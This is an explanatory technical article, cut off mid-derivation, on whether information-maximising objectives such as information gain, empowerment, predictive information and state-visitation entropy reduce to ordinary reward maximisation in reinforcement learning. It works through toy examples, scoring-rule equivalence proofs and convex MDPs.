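# Does information maximisation reduce to reward maximisation in intrinsically motivated agents?

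## What do information maximisation and reward maximisation mean, and what would a reduction be?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as they can. The reward is a number, and an engineer usually writes the rule that produces it, such as plus one for winning a game of chess or minus one for every time step spent in a maze. Intrinsic motivation, a term from psychology, covers behaviour, such as play and exploration, that is not driven by an external reward. Artificial agents have had counterparts of it for decades. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) cites AM, a 1976 program by Douglas Lenat that steered its search by rules for what is interesting. Jürgen Schmidhuber began building "curious" learning systems in 1990. Many later designs take their objective from information theory,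 the mathematics of uncertainty. For example, an agent may try to learn as much as it can about its surroundings, or to keep many outcomes within its reach.

Researchers disagree about whether an agent that maximises information does anything different from maximising a reward. Both kinds of agent choose the action with the highest expected value, so the two can seem to differ only in name. But a food pellet gives the same reward however much the agent already knows about it, while how much the agent can learn from looking at something again depends on what it learned the first time.

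### The agent, its environment and its reward

The standard model of an agent is a loop, described in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning*. At each discrete time step $t$, the agent is in a state $S_t$ and chooses an action $A_t$. One step later, it receives a reward $R_{t+1}$ and enters a new state $S_{t+1}$. In one of the chapter's examples, a robot collects empty drink cans in an office. Its state is its battery charge, high or low, and it can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go and recharge. It receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it.

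A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history of actions and observations. Its return is the expected sum of the rewards that follow from it:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}R_{t+1}\Big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma=0.9$, delaying a reward by ten steps reduces its weight to about a third. An optimal policy is one with the highest return.

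The loop forms a Markov decision process if the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. Often the agent can't observe all of this, and its problem is then partially observable. A robot with one camera, for example, sees only one room, so its observation $O_t$ gives it only partial information about the state. Such an agent can keep a belief $b$, a probability distribution over what it does not know, and update it by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the probability of each possibility by how well that possibility predicted the new observation and then rescales the results. This belief contains everything in the history that is relevant to the future, so it can itself serve as the state. Sutton and Barto allow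 part of a state to be "entirely mental or subjective", and one of their examples is not being sure where an object is.

If a belief may count as a state, a reward may depend on that belief, so a reward for learning something fits the formalism. We therefore need to specify what a reward may depend on, and papers draw this line in different places. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, describe an extrinsic reward as the output of a static function of the environment that does not depend on the agent's previous experience there. Zahedi, Martius and Ay (2018), in *Linear combination of one-step predictive information with an external reward*, define an intrinsic reward function as one that uses only the agent's own sensor, motor and controller signals, whereas an external one may use anything in the world. Mohamed and Rezende (2015),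 in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, count hunger as an intrinsic reward signal, along with boredom and curiosity.

Aubret and colleagues distinguish external from intrinsic reward in the way that matters for reduction. An external reward depends on the state of the world and the agent's action, but not on the agent's beliefs. An intrinsic reward is computed by the agent from its own beliefs, predictions or options. Hunger counts as external, since an empty stomach is a fact about the world even though it is inside the animal. The origin of the signal does not separate the two kinds of reward because, as Barto points out, the "agent" of the theory is only the part of an animal that learns from reward, and the part that issues the reward signals is in the same nervous system.

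### Entropy, mutual information and a hidden bit

The entropy of a variable $X$ measures, in bits, how uncertain its value is:

$$H(X)=-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has one bit of entropy and a coin with two heads has none. The term inside the sum, $-\log_2 p(x)$, is the surprise of a single outcome, so entropy is average surprise. Mutual information is the expected drop in the entropy of one variable on learning another:

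$$I(X;Y)=H(X)-H(X\mid Y)$$

It is the same in both directions and is zero when the variables are independent. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL divergence) compares two distributions over the same possibilities:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence is zero when $P$ and $Q$ agree everywhere and positive otherwise. If $Q$ is the belief before an observation and $P$ is the belief after it, the divergence averaged over the possible observations equals the mutual information between the observation and the unknown quantity.

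For example, an agent might be in a room with a hidden bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and never changes. The agent can LOOK, which reports the bit correctly with probability 0.9. It can watch STATIC, a screen that shows the result of a new fair coin toss each time. It can use the LAMP, a switch that reliably turns a lamp on or off.

Before the agent does anything, its uncertainty about the bit is one bit. After one LOOK it gives probability 0.9 to the value it saw and 0.1 to the other, and the entropy of that belief is

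$$-0.9\log_2 0.9-0.1\log_2 0.1\approx 0.469$$

The LOOK therefore gives $1-0.469=0.531$ bits of information about the hidden bit. The divergence of the new belief from the old is the same, $0.9\log_2(0.9/0.5)+0.1\log_2(0.1/0.5)\approx 0.531$.

Each outcome of a STATIC toss has probability one half, so each toss carries exactly one bit of surprise, as each LOOK reading does when the agent starts. But the toss is independent of the hidden bit and of every later toss, so watching it does not change the agent's belief, and the information gain is zero.

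Schmidhuber's early work on curious agents moved from rewarding surprise to rewarding gain. His first systems, in 1990, received a reward in proportion to their prediction error, on the optimistic assumption that a predictor improves wherever its error is high. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) recounts that follow-up work the next year pointed out the flaw in this assumption. Where the world is noisy, the error stays high forever, so an agent rewarded for error keeps seeking out noise. The remedy was to reward the predictor's improvement instead. Schmidhuber therefore regards both a screen of white noise and a room that is always dark as boring, since neither leaves the observer anything to learn.

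### Four quantities an agent might maximise

Information gain is the expected drop in the entropy of the agent's belief about the world after an observation. If $\theta$ stands for what the agent does not know, $h$ for its history so far and $a$ for the action it is considering, the gain is

$$I(\theta;O\mid h,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b_{\text{after}}\,\|\,b_{\text{before}})\big]$$

Jan Storck, Sepp Hochreiter and Schmidhuber first used this divergence as a reward for a learning agent in 1995. Pierre Baldi and Laurent Itti later called it "Bayesian surprise" and used it to explain where people direct their gaze. Its size depends on what the agent already believes, so the first LOOK brings 0.531 bits and the second only 0.211. The total from any number of LOOKs cannot exceed one bit, because there was only one bit to find out.

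William Bialek and colleagues proposed predictive information in 2001, though physicists had studied the same quantity in the 1980s under other names, among them excess entropy. It is the mutual information between the whole past of the agent's sensor readings and their whole future. That is rarely possible to calculate, so in practice Zahedi and colleagues use the version for one step. With $X_t$ for the sensor reading at step $t$,

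$$I(X_t;X_{t+1})=H(X_{t+1})-H(X_{t+1}\mid X_t)$$

They call the first term diversity and the second compliance. To score well, the agent has to produce varied readings and be able to predict each one from the one before. A robot does badly if it stays still, because its readings don't vary enough, or if it thrashes about at random, because it can't predict them.

Empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005, concerns what the agent could do. It treats the environment as a channel, with the action as the signal that goes in and a later observation as the signal that comes out, and takes the channel's capacity:

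$$\mathcal{E}(s)=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S'\mid s)$$

Here $A$ may be one action or a sequence of actions, and $S'$ is the state at the end. For the LAMP, the actions are the two positions of the switch, and the outcome is the lamp's next state. If the agent chooses each position half the time, the outcome has one bit of entropy, which falls to zero once the choice is known. The mutual information is therefore one bit, the maximum for two actions. If the wire to the lamp were cut, the mutual information would be zero.

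The agent has this one bit of empowerment even if it never touches the switch. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, stresses that empowerment depends on the state, the environment's dynamics and the available actions, not on the policy. An agent "maximises empowerment" by moving to states where empowerment is high. Mohamed and Rezende accordingly separate the distribution over action sequences, which is used only to compute the capacity, from the policy the agent follows, which a planning algorithm derives from the empowerment of each state.

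The last of the four, state-visitation entropy, looks at where a policy takes the agent. If $d_\pi(s)$ is the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$,

$$H(d_\pi)=-\sum_s d_\pi(s)\log_2 d_\pi(s)$$

The entropy of an agent's state visits is highest when the agent spends equal time in every state. Elad Hazan and colleagues made this entropy an exploration objective in its own right in 2019.

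These quantities are easy to confuse, but they can differ, as the lamp example shows. In some experiments, pursuing one also raises another. Zahedi and colleagues note, for example, that in the 1995 work a reward for information gain eventually led to high state entropy. The table gives long-run values in bits for three ways of treating the lamp when the agent senses only the lamp's state.

| What the agent does | Empowerment | State-visitation entropy | One-step predictive information | Information gain about the hidden bit |
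|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the lamp on | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flips the switch at every step | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sets the switch by a coin toss at every step | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The identity $H(S')=H(S'\mid S)+I(S';S)$, which Belikov uses, accounts for the two lower rows. It splits the entropy of the states into the part that the previous state leaves uncertain and the part that it predicts. With steady flipping, the whole bit is predictable, while with coin tossing, none of it is. "Information maximisation" therefore covers several different objectives, and a proof about one need not hold for the others.

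### The claim and the two camps

The claim under examination is that an agent which maximises information is, in effect, maximising a reward.

The broadest support for the reduction is the reward hypothesis, which Sutton put forward in 2004. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. If this is true of every goal, it is true of the goal of finding things out. Schmidhuber's curiosity reward puts the same idea into practice by computing how much the agent has just learned and giving that amount as reward to an ordinary learning algorithm.

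Laurent Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents, by contrast, take no reward from the environment and choose actions for what they will learn. Rubén Moreno-Bote and his co-workers go further. In their reward-free account, an animal aims to keep its future paths through states and actions as varied as possible, and food is a means to that. The reward hypothesis also has critics within reinforcement learning. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), David Abel and colleagues list it among the assumptions they want the field to relax.

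The camps are less opposed than they sound, because they often answer different questions. Schmidhuber rewards his agents for learning, yet he insists that what makes a thing interesting has no prior connection with pleasure from external rewards. Whether he thinks information reduces to reward depends on which of at least four meanings of "reduces" we use.

### Four senses of "reduces"

The weakest sense is reduction by definition, in which one calls the information quantity the reward. In Schmidhuber's version, a program compresses the agent's record of its experience. Whenever the program finds a way to store the record in fewer bits, the agent receives a reward proportional to the number of bits saved, and a general reinforcement learning algorithm maximises the sum of these rewards. This sense requires only a number for each step that the agent or its designer can compute, such as information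 gain or the empowerment of the current state. The reduction fails, or at least needs more work, where the quantity does not attach to single steps. State-visitation entropy, for example, describes how a policy spreads its time over all the states and has no value at any one of them. Where the reduction succeeds, it tells us little. An agent that receives a reward of 0.531 for its first LOOK and 0.211 for its second is maximising reward by stipulation, but it remains open whether any reward that ignored its beliefs would have made it act the same way.

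That open question concerns reduction by representation, in which some reward of a stated kind has exactly the same optimal policies as the information objective. The answer depends largely on which kind of reward is allowed. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) treat a goal as a preference between histories, or between gambles over histories, and ask when some reward and discount would rank all policies as the goal does. If the preferences obey the usual axioms of rational choice and the reward may depend on the entire history, such a reward always exists. One such reward equals, at each step, the amount by which that step improved the history. But computing it requires a complete memory of the history, so a bounded agent may be unable to do so. A Markov reward, which depends only on the latest observation and action, exists only if the preferences meet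 a further condition.

It also matters at what stage one is allowed to choose the reward. Mehran Shakerinava and Siamak Ravanbakhsh, in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022), note that any deterministic policy without memory is optimal for some reward, such as one that gives +1 when the agent does what the policy prescribes and −1 otherwise. Anyone who already knows what a curious agent will do in each state can write down such a reward. This would be a poor reduction, because one has to solve the information problem before finding the reward.

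Confirming a reduction by representation requires naming a class of rewards and proving that at least one of them has the same optimal policies as the objective in question. A single environment in which no reward in the class does so refutes the general claim for that class, but not for wider classes. A fixed reward for LOOK does not match 0.531 followed by 0.211, but this difference alone does not refute a reduction, because two objectives can assign different numbers and still make the same actions optimal.

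Instrumental reduction is the claim that the agent seeks information because, and to the extent that, doing so raises an external reward. Bowling and colleagues quote a hypothesis of this type from David Silver and colleagues, who proposed in 2021 that intelligence and all its abilities serve the maximisation of reward. Suppose that the agent in the room must name the hidden bit, for a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Without a LOOK, it is right half the time. After one LOOK, it is right nine times in ten, so it should be willing to give up as much as 0.4 of reward for that LOOK. If it doesn't have to name the bit, the LOOK has no value to it.

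Finding that agents seek more information when more reward is at stake, and stop when the answer could not change any choice that affects their reward, would confirm this reduction. An agent that gives up reward for an answer it can never use would count against it. Even that evidence needs careful interpretation, because a drive that is useful overall may not help in a particular case. Schmidhuber defends curiosity as a drive of this kind. He argues that a sufficiently powerful reward maximiser would discover for itself when exploring increases reward, but that a designer can save it a great deal of computation by building the drive in. He concedes that this argument leaves out the cases where curiosity does harm.

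Information maximisation can reduce to reward maximisation in the instrumental sense without doing so in the representational sense. Suppose the agent may LOOK a second time before it answers, but not a third. If the two readings agree, they confirm the answer it would have given anyway. If they disagree, both answers are equally likely. Averaged over both cases, its chance of being right is still 0.9, so the second LOOK adds 0.211 bits of information but no expected reward. A reward maximiser would decline the second LOOK if it carried even a small penalty, whereas an agent that counts bits may well accept the penalty. The bet therefore explains why an agent would look, but does not reproduce the behaviour of one that looks for the sake of information.

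Finally, reduction by mechanism concerns whether a single process inside the agent values information and external reward in the same way. Barto starts from the premise that the processes of learning and choice "don't care" whether a reward signal is intrinsic or extrinsic, and he quotes Schmidhuber's 1991 remark that curiosity needs no separate system. He adds that the idea needs clarification and that reward signals are only one component of motivation. Reading the code can settle the question for a computer program, but animals require experiments on the brain. If the same cells respond to information and to juice, and interfering with them disrupts the desire for both, that favours a shared mechanism. An intervention that removed curiosity but left the pursuit of food intact would be evidence against one.

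Evidence of this kind and a proof about policies cannot substitute for each other. A single learning process can add a reward for food to a reward for information, even though neither reward derives from the other. Conversely, the +1 and −1 reward of Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh fits a curious agent's choices perfectly even if the agent is only a stored list of what to do in each state, with no process that assigns value to anything.

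## Can information gain be written as an ordinary reward?

Of the four information objectives, information gain is the best candidate for a reduction by representation, because the standard theory already allows a belief to serve as a state. But a reward defined on beliefs is not an external reward. To make it external, the agent needs an extra action for reporting its beliefs, and someone must be able to check the report.

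### A reward on beliefs

Planning programs often solve a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) by treating the agent's belief $b$ as the state of a new problem. In this new problem, the reward for taking action $a$ is the average of the original reward $r$ over the states the agent might be in:

$$\rho(b,a)=\sum_s b(s)\,r(s,a)$$

Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues (2010), in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards (Extended Version)*, let $\rho$ be any function of the belief, such as the belief's negative entropy, rather than only an average of this kind. They call the result a ρPOMDP. The usual step-by-step calculation of the best policy still works, since it needs only a reward for each belief and the probabilities of the possible next beliefs.

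Zhitnikov, Sztyglic and Indelman (2023), in *No Compromise in Solution Quality*, let the reward depend on two consecutive beliefs. Information gain then fits directly, as the drop in entropy from one belief to the next:

$$R_{t+1}=H(b_t)-H(b_{t+1})$$

Their total reward is an ordinary reward on states plus a weighted term of this kind, where the weight sets how much information counts relative to the ordinary reward.

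Araya-López and colleagues consider the objection that information is always a means to something else, so a properly stated problem would reward that other thing and leave the belief out. They answer that designers sometimes separate gathering information from using it. A surveillance robot, for example, patrols an area before anyone knows what it will find or how to respond. In *Exploiting Submodular Value Functions for Scaling Up Active Perception*, Satsangi, Whiteson and colleagues (2020) add that someone outside the model, such as a human operator watching the camera feeds, often makes the eventual decision. These answers justify a belief reward as an engineering choice, but they do not settle whether an external reward could produce the same behaviour.

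### Why a reward on world states is not enough

Araya-López and colleagues use a hidden object to show a limit of external rewards. An agent that has searched every location but one knows where the object is without having seen it. Another agent might stand in the same spot and take the same action without having searched anywhere. A reward defined on states and actions is the same for both, although only the first agent knows where the object is. Adding the full search history to the state would distinguish them, but the number of states would explode.

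The hidden bit shows the general reason. Let $p$ be the agent's probability that the bit is 1. If the reward is $r(0)$ or $r(1)$ depending on the bit, its expected value is

$$(1-p)\,r(0)+p\,r(1)$$

As $p$ varies, this follows a straight line. The negative entropy of the belief follows a U-shaped curve, which is 0 when the agent is certain either way and −1 bit when $p=0.5$. A straight line that matches the curve at both ends is 0 everywhere, so it is one bit too high at $p=0.5$.

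This mismatch alone would not rule out a reduction, but the straight line also gives the agent no reason to prefer LOOK to STATIC. After a LOOK, $p$ is 0.9 half the time and 0.1 the other half, so its average is still 0.5. The expected value of any reward on the bit is therefore the same after a LOOK as before it, and watching STATIC doesn't change it either. With a convex curve, which bends upwards, the average after an observation can only rise or stay level. Minus entropy is such a curve, and its average rise is exactly the information gain.

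A designer could instead attach a fixed reward to the LOOK action itself, but the agent would then receive as much reward for the hundredth LOOK as for the first.

### Paying for a forecast

Suppose the agent can also report a forecast $q$, which gives a probability for each possible answer, and someone who knows the true answer $s$ pays it $\log_2 q(s)$. Statisticians call this the logarithmic scoring rule. The payment is never positive. It is zero if the forecast gave the truth a probability of one, and it falls without limit as that probability approaches zero. If the agent's belief is $b$, its expected payment is

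$$\sum_s b(s)\log_2 q(s)=-H(b)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b\,\|\,q)$$

The KL divergence is zero only when $q$ equals $b$, so the agent does best by reporting its actual belief. Its expected reward is then $-H(b)$.

Before it does anything in the room with the hidden bit, the agent's best forecast is one half for each value, which pays −1 whatever the bit is. After one LOOK, it reports 0.9 for the value it saw. If that value is right, it receives $\log_2 0.9\approx-0.152$, and if it is wrong, $\log_2 0.1\approx-3.322$. The expected payment is

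$$0.9\times(-0.152)+0.1\times(-3.322)\approx-0.469$$

LOOK raises the expected reward from −1 to −0.469, and this increase of 0.531 equals the information gain. Watching STATIC leaves the expected reward at −1.

This payment is an external reward, because it depends only on the bit and on the forecast, which is one of the agent's actions. An agent that reports 0.9 for the right answer receives −0.152, whether it worked out the answer or guessed. For any fixed forecast, the expected payment is again a straight line in $p$, and it touches the entropy curve where $p$ equals the forecast. The agent's best forecast is the one whose line is highest at its current belief, and taking the highest line at every value of $p$ gives the whole curve. The reward on world states gave only one line, so it could not match the curve.

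The designer can also reward each step's gain separately by recording the last forecast and rewarding the improvement, $\log_2 q_{t+1}(s)-\log_2 q_t(s)$. The designer must then fix the first forecast, because an agent that could choose it would start with an absurd one and earn a large reward for correcting it.

### The equivalence proof

Satsangi, Whiteson and colleagues prove a general version of this result for two kinds of problem. The first is the ρPOMDP with a belief reward that is piecewise linear and convex, meaning the highest of a finite set of straight lines (or flat planes, if there are more than two states). The second is the "POMDP with information rewards", designed by Matthijs Spaan and colleagues, in which the agent makes a prediction at each step alongside its ordinary action and receives a reward that depends on the prediction and the true state.

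The proof turns a belief-reward problem into a prediction problem by creating one prediction for each line. A line is specified by a number $\alpha(s)$ for each state $s$, and its prediction gives a reward of $\alpha(s)$ if the true state is $s$. Predictions do not affect the world or what the agent observes. The proof then matches each policy for the belief-reward problem with one that takes the same ordinary actions and always makes the prediction with the highest expected reward.

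The proof is by induction on the number of steps left. The belief reward is defined as the height of the highest line at the agent's belief, which is also the expected reward from the best prediction, so the immediate rewards in the two problems are equal. Both policies take the same ordinary actions, so the possible observations, their probabilities and the resulting beliefs are also the same. Therefore, if the two policies have equal value with $t-1$ steps left, they have equal value with $t$ steps left.

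The conversion also works in the other direction if the agent always makes its best prediction. The values agree for every policy and every belief, so the best ordinary actions do too, as a reduction by representation requires.

Satsangi and colleagues give an example with two states and two lines, which touch the entropy curve at probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. The resulting rewards are −0.35 for a correct prediction and −1.21 for a wrong one, close to the natural logarithms of 0.7 (−0.357) and 0.3 (−1.204). The example is therefore a logarithmic score with only two permitted forecasts.

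Entropy is a smooth curve and would need infinitely many lines, so the theorem covers it only approximately. With the two forecasts in the example, a first LOOK is worth 0.489 bits instead of the true 0.531, and more forecasts improve the approximation. Araya-López and colleagues had already bounded the resulting error in the value of a policy, and their bound shrinks to zero as the points where the lines touch the curve become denser. Proving the bound took extra work because the standard argument for such approximations fails near certainty, where the entropy curve becomes infinitely steep.

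In a small problem, a finite list of forecasts can be exact. An agent that may LOOK at most twice can only assign a probability of 0.5, 0.9, 0.1, 0.988 or 0.012 to the value 1. Five forecasts, one at each of these probabilities, reproduce the entropy at every belief the agent can reach.

The agent has to choose both an action and a prediction at every step, but this adds little computation to planning. The prediction affects only the reward, and the ordinary action affects only what the agent will observe, so Satsangi and colleagues let the planner choose the two separately. They applied the method to records of people walking through a shopping mall, where the agent had to choose which cameras to use. Rewarding accurate predictions of people's positions worked better than a common state-based reward, which the agent received for having a person somewhere in a camera's view. An agent that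 considered only the next step tended to choose cameras covering the place where it believed the person to be, whereas one that planned ten steps ahead looked where the person might go next and collected modestly more reward.

The equivalence does not extend to every reward on beliefs. The maximum of a set of straight lines is always convex, so prediction rewards can encourage an agent to learn something but not to keep it unknown. *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning (Revised version)* (Thomas, Hutin and Buffet, 2020) gives examples that the equivalence does not cover. A medical or household system may need to learn some facts while learning as little as possible about confidential ones. A museum monitor may receive a reward only when its probability for a visitor's location passes a fixed threshold, which makes the reward jump at that point. Information gain avoids these problems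 because negative entropy is convex.

### When the payment is only for being right

Many learning systems use a simpler payment of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Satsangi, Lim and colleagues (2020), in *Maximizing Information Gain in Partially Observable Environments via Prediction Rewards*, work out how far this departs from entropy. An agent that always names the most probable of $n$ answers has an expected payment equal to that answer's probability. After subtracting a constant, so that the payment never exceeds minus the entropy, they show that the gap between the two at any belief is at most

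$$-1+\ln(e+n-1)$$

The bound is in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). For the hidden bit, $n=2$ and the bound is 0.31 nats, or 0.45 bits.

For larger questions, the guarantee is weak. With 2,500 possible answers, the bound is about 6.8 nats, while the entropy can only range from 0 to 7.8. The gap also grows from near zero when the agent knows nothing to the full 6.8 nats when it is certain, so it can change the ranking of actions. For example, narrowing 2,500 equally likely answers down to two removes about 91 percent of the entropy but raises the expected reward only to one half. Increasing the reward for a correct answer to 6 helps a little, reducing the bound to about 5.2 nats by the general form of the theorem.

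Rewarding predictions only for being right or wrong can also give an informative observation no value, as with the second LOOK. The paper's remedy is to offer the agent more kinds of prediction with different stakes, including an option to abstain that earns the same reward whatever the truth is. Adding enough options makes the error as small as one likes, for the same reason that permitting more forecasts improves the logarithmic score.

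The paper still uses a right-or-wrong reward in its experiments, with a system of two neural networks called a deep anticipatory network. One network chooses where to look, and the other predicts the answer from what the system has seen. The first network receives a reward of 1 whenever the prediction is correct. In one test, the system chose one of ten cameras at each step to locate shoppers on a grid of 50 by 50 cells, which gives the 2,500 answers above. It tracked people better than a system that chose cameras at random and a system rewarded for getting a person in view. The simple reward can therefore be useful in practice even when the bound is loose.

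The logarithmic reward would also have been easy to supply, because the training program already computed the log score at every update. The predicting network learned by minimising cross-entropy, a standard training loss equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true answer.

### Adding up the gains

So far the comparison has concerned the value of a single observation, but a policy is judged by its return. If the rewards are drops in entropy and there is no discounting, every intermediate term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. All of them cancel:

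$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[H(b_t)-H(b_{t+1})\big]=H(b_0)-H(b_T)$$

The rewards form a telescoping sum, so their total is the entropy at the start minus the entropy at the end. For two LOOKs, the expected entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.469 and then to 0.258, so the expected gains total $0.531+0.211=0.742$ bits.

The second figure is an average over two cases. With probability 0.82 the readings agree, and the entropy falls by 0.374 bits. With probability 0.18 they disagree, which returns the agent to complete uncertainty and raises the entropy by 0.531 bits. An agent that computes its reward as the KL divergence of the new belief from the old one would receive 0.096 when the readings agree and 0.737 when they disagree, so its larger reward would come in the case where an agent rewarded for reducing entropy is penalised. Both rewards average 0.211, so the two agents rank policies in the same way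 as long as only expected reward matters.

Every policy starts with the same entropy, so maximising the sum of information gains over a fixed number of steps is the same as minimising the expected final entropy. Rewarding the agent once, at the final step, with the logarithmic score of its forecast has the same effect. The reduction is exact in this setting because the same ways of gathering information are optimal under this single external reward and under the intrinsic reward given at every step.

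The result depends on the hidden quantity staying fixed. If the agent is tracking a moving person, its uncertainty also grows as the person moves. The intermediate entropies still cancel when the drops are added up, so the total depends only on how well the agent can locate the person at the last step. It no longer measures how much the agent learned from its observations. A surveillance system has to know where people are throughout, which is why Satsangi and colleagues reward the quality of the belief at every step.

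Discounting also breaks the identity. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the sum becomes

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[H(b_t)-H(b_{t+1})\big]=H(b_0)-(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{t-1}H(b_t)-\gamma^{T-1}H(b_T)$$

With discounting, the intermediate entropies no longer cancel, so the timing of each gain matters. At $\gamma=0.9$, two LOOKs are worth $0.531+0.9\times0.211\approx0.721$. If the agent watches STATIC for one step first, they are worth 0.649, even though the agent ends up knowing just as much. Discounting can therefore change which policy is best, but it does not prevent the reduction. The formula gives rewards that match the discounted gains: a fraction $1-\gamma$ of the logarithmic score at each step before the last, and the full score at the last step.

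### What the external reward requires

The reduction works only if the agent has the right prior and the right model of its observations. Suppose that LOOK is broken and reports the bit correctly only half the time, but the agent still believes that it is right nine times in ten. After a LOOK, the agent's entropy still falls by 0.531 bits, which it records as information gain. But the value to which it gives probability 0.9 is correct only half the time, so the average reward for its forecast falls from −1 to about −1.74. The agent will make the same choices under either reward, since it computes both expectations from the same faulty model. But a learning algorithm that adjusted the policy using the forecast rewards actually received would learn to avoid LOOK, while one that used the agent's own information gain would keep choosing it.

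Someone also has to choose the question. Satsangi and colleagues speak of a "feature of interest", which might be people's positions but not their speeds. In the room with the hidden bit, STATIC is worthless only because the question is about that bit. If the question were what the screen showed a moment ago, each toss would be worth a full bit to an agent that had watched it. If the agent were instead asked to forecast its next observation, whoever gives the reward wouldn't need to know the answer in advance, because the observation would soon provide it. But the agent would then do best by seeking observations it could already predict, and it would earn the highest possible reward in a room that is always dark.

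For other questions, whoever computes the reward must know the answer before the agent does. Satsangi, Lim and colleagues assume that the answer is available during training, from labelled data. The reward must also stay hidden from the agent until it has finished. An agent that reports 0.9 for one value of the bit and then sees a reward of −0.152 knows that it was right, so it has learned more from the reward than from the LOOK. The POMDP proofs avoid this problem because the agent updates its belief only from its actions and observations, not from its reward. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent that sees its reward at every step could use it to infer the answer.

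In some problems, nobody can score an agent's forecasts to calculate its reward. *Active Learning of MDP Models*, by Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues, uses belief-dependent rewards for an agent that has to learn how its environment responds to its actions. In a simulator, the programmer knows the true probabilities of those responses and could score the agent's forecasts of them. In an unfamiliar environment nobody knows those probabilities, but the agent can still compute its expected information gain from its own beliefs.

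## Which information objectives can no fixed reward capture?

A reward is fixed if the number for each state and action stays the same whatever policy the agent follows. Information gain measures how much an agent learned, and one can calculate it for a single history from what the agent did and saw. State-visitation entropy and predictive information describe a policy as a whole, which makes them harder to turn into rewards. In some very simple environments, no fixed reward has exactly the same optimal policies as either of them.

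### The return is linear in occupancy

A policy's occupancy, $d_\pi(s,a)$, is the long-run share of time it spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. If an agent spends a quarter of its time in a state with a reward of 3 and the rest in a state with a reward of 1, its average reward is $0.25\times3+0.75\times1=1.5$. In general,

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,d_\pi(s,a)$$

The return is therefore linear in occupancy. If one policy's occupancy is halfway between those of two others, its return is halfway between their returns. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) proves that the formula also holds for the discounted return, after rescaling, if the occupancy gives earlier steps more weight.

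An occupancy is possible only if its shares add up to one and, in the long run, the agent enters each state as often as it leaves it. These conditions are linear too, so the possible occupancies form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners. A fixed reward defines a direction, and the optimal policies are those whose occupancies lie furthest in that direction. At least one corner is always optimal, and the corners correspond to deterministic policies. If two occupancies are both optimal, so is every occupancy between them.

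### Two rooms

Suppose an agent chooses at every step whether to be in room A or room B. If $x$ is the share of time it spends in A, its state-visitation entropy is zero when $x$ is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of one bit at $x=0.5$. Many policies split the time evenly, such as alternating between the rooms or tossing a fair coin at every step.

A fixed reward on the rooms gives a return of

$$x\,r(A)+(1-x)\,r(B)$$

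If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ differ, the best policy spends all its time in the room with the larger reward, which gives the lowest possible entropy. If they are equal, every policy is optimal, including the ones that never leave a room. So no reward on the rooms has exactly the policies that split their time evenly as its optimal policies.

A reward on actions does slightly better. If the agent receives 1 each time it changes rooms, its best policy is to alternate, which splits its time evenly. But an agent that tosses a coin at every step to decide whether to move has the same entropy over rooms and collects only half the reward.

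Even this partial success depends on the layout. Suppose A and B are connected only by a hall, and the agent must go from the hall to one of the rooms and then straight back. It spends half its time in the hall whatever it does. If it divides its visits equally between the rooms, its entropy is 1.5 bits, and if it always visits the same room, its entropy is 1 bit. Any fixed reward on states and actions gives a fixed total for a trip to each room. If the totals differ, the agent should visit only the room with the higher total. If they are the same, visiting only one room is as good as dividing visits equally, so no fixed reward makes the agent prefer the even split.

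This failure can occur in a larger class of problems, which Zahavy and colleagues call convex Markov decision processes (convex MDPs), where the agent minimises a convex function of its occupancy. Maximising entropy is one example, because negative entropy is convex, and imitating an expert's occupancy is another. Zahavy and colleagues prove that for some convex MDPs, no fixed reward has the same optimal occupancies. Every fixed reward has at least one deterministic optimal policy, but a convex MDP may have none, for example when the function is negative entropy.

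### A reward that keeps changing

The same paper shows that an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can still solve these problems if the reward changes as it learns. The method relies on Fenchel duality, which again builds a convex curve from the highest of its tangent lines, as the forecasts did for information gain. For a convex function $f$ of occupancy,

$$f(d)=\max_\lambda\big[\lambda\cdot d-f^*(\lambda)\big],\qquad f^*(\lambda)=\max_y\big[\lambda\cdot y-f(y)\big]$$

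Here $\lambda$ is a list of slopes, one for each state and action, $\lambda\cdot d$ multiplies each slope by the matching occupancy and adds the results, and $f^*(\lambda)$ sets the height of the line. Minimising $f$ then becomes a game between two players:

$$\min_d f(d)=\min_d\max_\lambda\big[\lambda\cdot d-f^*(\lambda)\big]$$

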